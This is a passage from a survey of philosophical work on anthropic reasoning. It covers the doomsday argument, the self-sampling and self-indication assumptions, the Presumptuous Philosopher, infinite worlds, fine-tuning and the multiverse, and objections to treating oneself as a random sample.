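Mogensen responds by doubting that we are so important. Perhaps the world's institutions are so complex that anything you do about extinction has almost no influence on the long-run future. He leans towards this answer but is unsure what it implies for efforts to prevent extinction.

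Given his numbers, we don't seem to need the way out, because the second argument fails for the same reason as the first. By his own account, your location already places you among the first 100 billion people. They exist on either hypothesis, and they include all 10 billion important ones. So you have a 10% chance of being important whichever total is right, and learning that you are doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses. Your location doesn't tell you your exact birth rank either, but Mogensen agrees that learning the rank makes no difference.

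Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, starts from the Principal Principle rather than from SSA or SIA. Thomas holds that known chances should fix your credences when your evidence picks out at most one centered world in each possible world, so that you know who and when you are however things turn out. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that humanity ends after 100 billion people and a 1/2 chance that it reaches 100 quadrillion, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth person. You now know your place in either history, so your credence in an early end should be 1/2.

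Ordinary conditionalization then requires you to have favoured the longer history by a million to one before you learned your rank. Thomas doesn't find this troubling, because at that stage you had essentially no idea who or when you were, and we have no reliable sense of what someone in that condition should believe. The principle also gives Beauty a credence of 1/3 in heads. If she learned that it was Monday, she should follow the chances and consider heads and tails equally likely. The same would be true if she learned that this was either the heads awakening or the Tuesday one. All three awakenings must therefore have been equally likely to begin with.

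SIA gives the same answers, but Thomas reaches them without a reference class and without treating your existence as evidence. The principle leads to a more general rule that, in many cases, your credence that you are F, given that you are G, should be the expected number of people who are both F and G divided by the expected number who are G. Thomas notes that this rule is closely related to one that Manley calls "Typicality" in the manuscript, which Thomas dates to 2014.

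Thomas accepts one consequence while admitting that it is unsatisfying. Suppose the longer history consists of a million widely separated copies of the first 100 billion people. Even with excellent evidence about your surroundings, you couldn't tell which copy you were in, so you should be extremely confident that the longer history is the real one, whatever the chances.

Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that only SIA avoids doomsday-style conclusions. In the central case, Adam doesn't know who he is. He thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants or enough to bring the total number of people to 10 billion. Because he rejects SIA, his existence doesn't make him favour the larger total. A voice then tells him that he is the first human. He was certain to be the first if there is only ever one person, but had a 1 in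 10 billion chance of it otherwise, so he becomes almost sure that he will have no descendants. If God adds that he will have billions of descendants unless the next 20 coin tosses all land heads, then by the same reasoning he should expect 20 heads.

This also counts against narrowing the reference class. Before the voice speaks, Adam could be any of the 10 billion people, so he has no grounds for leaving the later ones out. If he didn't update on learning that he is first, his credence in the larger total would stay the same, whereas learning that he was a later person would make him certain of it. Before hearing either answer, he could therefore expect his credence in the larger total to rise on average. Compartmentalized Conditionalization has the same fault in case B.

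Ćirković argues instead that Adam should expect something to stop him from carrying out his plan, rather than expect a deer. Adelstein replies with a case in which humanity faces few threats other than a device that will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up as 47. Anyone who thinks the doomsday argument makes a small total number of people likely should then expect 47. It would also be odd for Adam to predict that he won't have sex merely because it would lead to many descendants.

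Adelstein's claim that only SIA avoids the doomsday result holds for views that give Adam a definite prior before he knows who he is and then have him conditionalize. Thomas's theory meets both conditions and avoids the result, but only by favouring populous worlds before Adam knows who he is, as SIA does. Adelstein assigns even odds to an Adam who has not yet considered that he exists, and then needs SIA to offset what the voice tells him. Thomas holds that because the coin is fair, Adam should have even odds after he learns who he is, and that his earlier credences must be consistent with this.

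SIA can still make you confident that improbable events happened in the past. If a poker game a century ago would have led to a vast population only after a long run of royal flushes, someone who follows SIA should believe that the players drew them. Adelstein defends treating past and future events differently, arguing that past events can explain evidence you already have, including your own existence, and future events cannot.

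## Rules that favour populous worlds, and the case for rejecting the idea

SIA cancels the doomsday argument by favouring worlds with more people in your position. Bostrom's main objection to SIA is that it favours these worlds far too strongly.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

In Bostrom's example, physicists have narrowed their search for a fundamental theory to two candidates. The evidence supports both equally, but theory B implies a trillion times as many observers as theory A. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the two theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes B a trillion times more likely.

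Running the experiment might not change the philosopher's mind. Suppose the result favours A, and only one run in a billion would give this result if B were true. SIA still favours B by 1,000 to 1, because 1,000 times as many people would get this result by chance in B's universe as would get it in A's.

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the philosopher confuses two kinds of sampling. If a forest contains one pack of five wolves and another of ten, a wolf you happen to spot probably comes from the larger pack. But suppose the forest contains a single pack, which is equally likely to have five wolves or ten, and someone has promised to show you a wolf. You then learn nothing about the size of the pack from seeing one. Burock thinks the physicists' case is like this, since only one theory is true and you exist whichever it is. A defender of SIA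 would deny that you were bound to exist under either theory, so the wolf example doesn't settle the disagreement.

Carlsmith thinks the philosopher's conclusion may be worth accepting, but he doesn't commit to it. He calls it a candidate for a "good bullet", a counterintuitive result accepted in exchange for a simple theory that settles many other problems. He compares it to the Repugnant Conclusion in population ethics, which says that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Philosophers who reject that conclusion have ended up with theories that look even worse.

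His stronger reason is that the philosopher uses the same reasoning as thirders. Dorr's argument for 1/3 already implied that Beauty should be almost certain of tails if tails meant a vast number of awakenings. In both cases the shift in confidence comes from the number of people, or awakenings, in your position, even though a fair coin has a known chance and a theory of physics doesn't.

Carlsmith also holds that SSA is comparably presumptuous. Suppose two theories agree about everything humans can observe, but one adds a trillion alien observers for every human. If the aliens belong to your reference class, finding that you are human favours the theory without them by about a trillion to one, again without any experiment. Leaving the aliens out of the reference class avoids this result but brings back the problem of justifying the choice of class.

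Manley's second option treats strange results as failures in marginal cases, but Carlsmith suggests that this result may be correct. Even if it is wrong, the case is hard to call marginal, because cosmologists compare theories that imply different numbers of observers. Someone who trusted SIA elsewhere but not here would also need a way to tell when it fails.

In a more extreme version of the problem, someone invents a hypothesis that an absurd number of people in hidden realms share your evidence, and can raise the number faster than you can lower your credence in the hypothesis. Carlsmith takes this seriously, but points out that expected utility theory has a similar problem with invented stakes and that few people have abandoned it for that reason.

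### Infinitely many observers

Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, explains why SIA makes you certain that the universe is infinite. Suppose you give a prior of one in a million to an infinite universe in which infinitely many people have your evidence, and the remaining probability to a finite universe in which a billion people do. If you count only a billion trillion of those people in the infinite universe, the odds in its favour are already about a million to one. Counting more of them raises the odds without limit.

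Many cosmologists think the universe is probably infinite, so this certainty might happen to be correct. But SIA then gives no way to favour one infinite world over another. Carlsmith imagines that God has a button that creates infinitely many copies of you, and presses it once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. The number of copies is infinite either way, so SIA seems to leave the odds even, although it would favour tails by two to one if each press created a million copies.

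SSA has the same trouble with proportions. Imagine an infinite row of people whose jackets alternate between red and blue. If you count along the row, half the jackets are red. If you count two people in red for every one in blue, you still reach everybody eventually, but the proportion in red comes out as two thirds. You could require the count to go outwards through space or forwards through time, but Dorr and Arntzenius ask what would make any such order the right one, especially since relativity allows many ways of dividing spacetime into moments.

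SSA can also make you certain that the universe is finite. If only finitely many people in an infinite reference class have your evidence, their share of the class is zero, so SSA gives that world zero weight. Gunter thinks SIA is easier to adapt to infinite worlds. SIA can give every observer in such a world a weight of 1, whereas SSA has to divide a fixed total among infinitely many observers, so each gets zero. But the SIA weights then add up to infinity, so they don't yield probabilities.

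Isaacs and colleagues describe how to find a suitable rule, which cosmologists call the measure problem, as an open question. Carlsmith again replies that other useful theories, including expected utility theory, also break down in infinite cases. That is a good reason to keep using SIA for finite problems, but cosmologists can't just assume that the universe is finite.

### Losing the evidence in a vast universe

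Compartmentalized Conditionalization appears to give the right answer about the Presumptuous Philosopher. If both universes are so large that someone in each almost certainly has your evidence, the odds stay even. But the rule also gives no weight to some evidence that ought to count.

In "Measuring a Parameter", Dorr and Arntzenius's case of the two theories about a physical parameter, the result 34.31 should favour the first theory by a factor of 50 (1 in 20 experimenters against 1 in 1,000). SIA and SSA both agree, provided that the theories imply equal populations. Under Compartmentalized Conditionalization, the factor depends on how many experimenters you would expect to share the rest of your evidence, such as your memories and surroundings:

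| Expected number who share the rest of your evidence | Chance that one of them gets 34.31 on the first theory | Chance on the second theory | Factor favouring the first theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 50 |
| 1,000 | Almost 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | Almost 1 | 0.99995 | 1.00005 |

Radford Neal, who defends a purely de dicto approach, proposes ignoring the possibility that the universe is large enough for this to happen. Dorr and Arntzenius call that "patently unreasonable". You could instead describe your evidence so precisely that nobody else could share it, for instance by including the exact value of some continuous quantity in your brain. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that this greatly exaggerates how closely anyone's beliefs could track such a quantity.

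Detailed evidence also makes the rule favour large worlds. Isaacs and colleagues illustrate this with Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, which holds every possible 410-page book in a certain format, well over 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ books. Suppose there is either one universe or a multiverse of 10¹⁰⁰ independent universes, and you give the multiverse a prior probability of one in a million. Each universe has room for fewer than 10¹⁵⁰ different books. You read one of the library's books, and it is gibberish.

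Almost certainly, no one would ever read that exact text, even in the multiverse. But someone reading it is nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely there as in a single universe, so the odds for the multiverse rise from one in a million to about 10⁹⁴ to 1. Reading a history of the Napoleonic wars would have much the same effect. Other observations can't easily lower the odds again, because you can learn by looking around that there are brown horses, but not that there are no blue horses anywhere.

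Compartmentalized Conditionalization therefore favours huge worlds and stops you from using observations to choose between them. It doesn't entirely avoid the Presumptuous Philosopher problem either. When two populations are both so small that probably nobody in either has your evidence, the chance that someone does is roughly proportional to population, so the rule gives almost the same answer as SIA.

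### Fine-tuning and the multiverse

Sometimes the three rules agree. Physics suggests that very few universes with laws like ours would have the right constants for life. Many people take our existence as evidence for a multiverse, since with enough universes, some would probably contain life. The philosopher Ian Hacking compared this reasoning to that of a gambler who walks in, sees a double six and concludes that there must have been many earlier rolls, even though earlier rolls don't make a double six on *this* roll any more likely. Roger White similarly argued that other universes don't make *this* one any more likely to contain life.

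Isaacs and colleagues test that claim with a small model. There is either one universe or four, and each is a room with a one in four chance of being black. You find yourself in a black room. The table shows how much this multiplies the odds for four universes:

| Rule | Every room has an occupant | Each room has a 1 in 10 chance of an occupant |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 4 | 4 |
| SSA | 1 | About 3.4 |
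| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | About 2.7 | About 3.8 |

All three rules favour the multiverse when life is rare. But SIA favours it by a factor of n, the number of universes in the multiverse, whatever the chance of life, because a lower chance reduces the expected number of people on both hypotheses by the same proportion. So White was right that this isn't really an argument from fine-tuning.

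Isaacs and colleagues then prove two theorems that cover many other rules. Both theorems assume that:

- universes are independent and have the same chances of turning out in any given way, however many there are;
- people's evidence depends only on what is inside their own universe;
- two worlds keep their relative odds if their inhabited universes match in every way that matters to evidence;
- you know that someone exists.

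The first theorem is that your evidence must then favour a multiverse of n universes over a single one whenever n is less than 1/p, where p is the chance that a universe contains life. Suppose p is 1/10. The chance that exactly one universe has life is 10% if there is one universe and 18% if there are two. You can't tell from inside an inhabited universe whether there is also an empty one, so your evidence can't cancel this advantage for two universes.

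The second theorem removes the limit on n but adds the assumption that your evidence wouldn't favour a single universe if every universe contained life. This assumption can fail under SSA, for example if our universe has unusually few people in it. When it holds, the factor for the multiverse is at least (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p, which approaches 1/p as n grows.

Real proposals may not fit these assumptions. The universes in physicists' theories are not fully independent, and if a God wanted life somewhere, a solitary universe would be more likely to contain it than one universe among many. But the theorems don't rely on Indifference or on treating you as a random sample, so rejecting the heuristic wouldn't by itself undermine the argument for a multiverse.

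### Rejecting the heuristic

Adlam comes closest to Manley's third option. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about your place in the world. The first is only "superficially" self-locating. If you wake without an alarm, you may not know what time it is, but biological processes determined when you woke, and your credences can reflect what you know about them. Uncertainty is "pure" when you know what the world is like but not which of several people with identical experiences you are. Dr. Evil is in this position. No process placed him in one body instead of the other, so Adlam sees nothing for his credences to reflect.

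Adlam's argument against Indifference starts from ordinary probability, where the result of giving equal credence to each possibility depends on how you divide the possibilities up. If you drop a needle on a wooden floor, the chance that it crosses a crack depends on whether you treat all angles as equally likely or all vertical distances between its ends as equally likely. You can tell which division to use from how people actually drop needles. The Dr. Evil case involves no such process, so Adlam finds no reason to give each person an equal share of credence.

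Betting doesn't supply a reason either. In one of Adlam's cases, five copies of you receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, then spend a year in a coma, fed in proportion to their numbers. When they wake, each must bet on which number it has. Betting on 1 wins the most money in total if every copy counts equally. But if you cared about copies in proportion to their body mass, you might want them all to bet on 10. Adlam concludes that the credences we use in such bets only express how much we care about each copy.

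This shows that betting can't establish Indifference, but the principle could still be true for other reasons. Adlam has to accept that it is rational to be 52% sure that you are in room 2 of ten identical rooms. That confidence looks arbitrary, even if no bet can show that it is wrong.

Adlam accepts random-sample reasoning in the hotel case, because the guests chose their rooms and a real process put you in yours. She also accepts Bostrom's advice that drivers judging which lane is faster should think of themselves as random samples of everyone on the road. She recommends keeping opinions about the world separate from purely self-locating ones, as Compartmentalized Conditionalization does. So if God had instead created 21 identical people and put one in each room, a red wall would be no evidence about how many rooms were red. On her view, the result 34.31 would also favour neither theory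 in a universe full of people just like you.

Burock argues that the method isn't specific to observers. Suppose there are 3 green balls in one group and 5,000 in another, and you find yourself holding one of the balls. You would naturally be 5000/5003 confident that it came from the larger group. The arithmetic is the same in a case Bostrom takes from John Leslie, in which people receive emeralds in two different centuries. Burock sees both as examples of the general problem of assigning probabilities when you don't know how something was selected.

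Burock then poses a dilemma. If observers matter because of their private, first-person experience, physics can't determine how many there are, and nobody can count them from the outside. If they matter only as physical systems, ordinary statistics applies to them as it does to wolves and marbles. A defender of the heuristic can accept the second alternative without giving up much, since treating yourself like a randomly drawn marble is still treating yourself as a random sample.

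Burock also claims that things you can't tell apart should count as a single outcome. That can't be right in general, because a random draw from an urn with 999 identical red balls and one blue ball will be red 99.9% of the time.

Burock treats the hotel as a standard sampling problem. Nobody had promised you a red room, so finding yourself in one is evidence. But the same reasoning applies to the red jacket in case C if nobody had told you its colour in advance. Anyone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 in the dark, as Burock's wolf example suggests, then becomes almost certain of heads, as under SSA.

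Boltzmann brains give another reason to reject Indifference. Dorr and Arntzenius describe a theory in which a fixed stock of particles interacts forever, so that every possible observation eventually occurs. The theory is simple, and nothing we see contradicts it. Its one obvious defect is that almost all observers would form by chance, last only briefly, and have experiences nothing like ours. If being atypical could never be evidence against a theory, no observation could count against this one.

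Indifference creates a problem even when the brains' experiences match ours. Dogramaci and colleagues take this problem from a 2025 paper by Elga. Suppose good science supports a theory on which most people with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. Under Indifference, you must either reject the theory or think that you are probably a Boltzmann brain and massively deceived, in which case you have little reason to trust the science.

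Their alternative is to give deceived observers a lower prior than others in the same world, say a tenth as much. Suppose you are about to open your eyes in a room where you know you will see a red wall, and there is a 1% chance that trick lighting will fool you. While your eyes are shut, nothing deceives you, so the lower prior applies only once you open them. On the version of the view based on SIA, your credence in trick lighting then falls from 1% to about 0.1%, as you knew it would, so you could make yourself more confident that the lighting is normal just by opening your eyes.

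The version based on SSA can also conflict with known chances. Suppose one undeceived person exists on Monday, and a fair coin tossed that night decides whether Tuesday's only person is deceived (heads) or not (tails). Under this version, the person on Monday should be 20/31, or about 65%, confident of heads, even though the coin is fair and has not been tossed yet. The SIA version gives 1/2.

Dogramaci and colleagues don't settle on a solution, and they admit that even defining who counts as deceived is hard. Defining deceived people as those whose rational beliefs are badly wrong would be circular, because the theory is supposed to determine which beliefs are rational.

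Their proposal doesn't change the answer in the hotel case. None of the guests is deceived, so they all get equal weight, and being in a red room still favours the mostly red hotel by 20 to 1. You would still reason as if you were drawn at random, but some observers could be more likely to be drawn than others.
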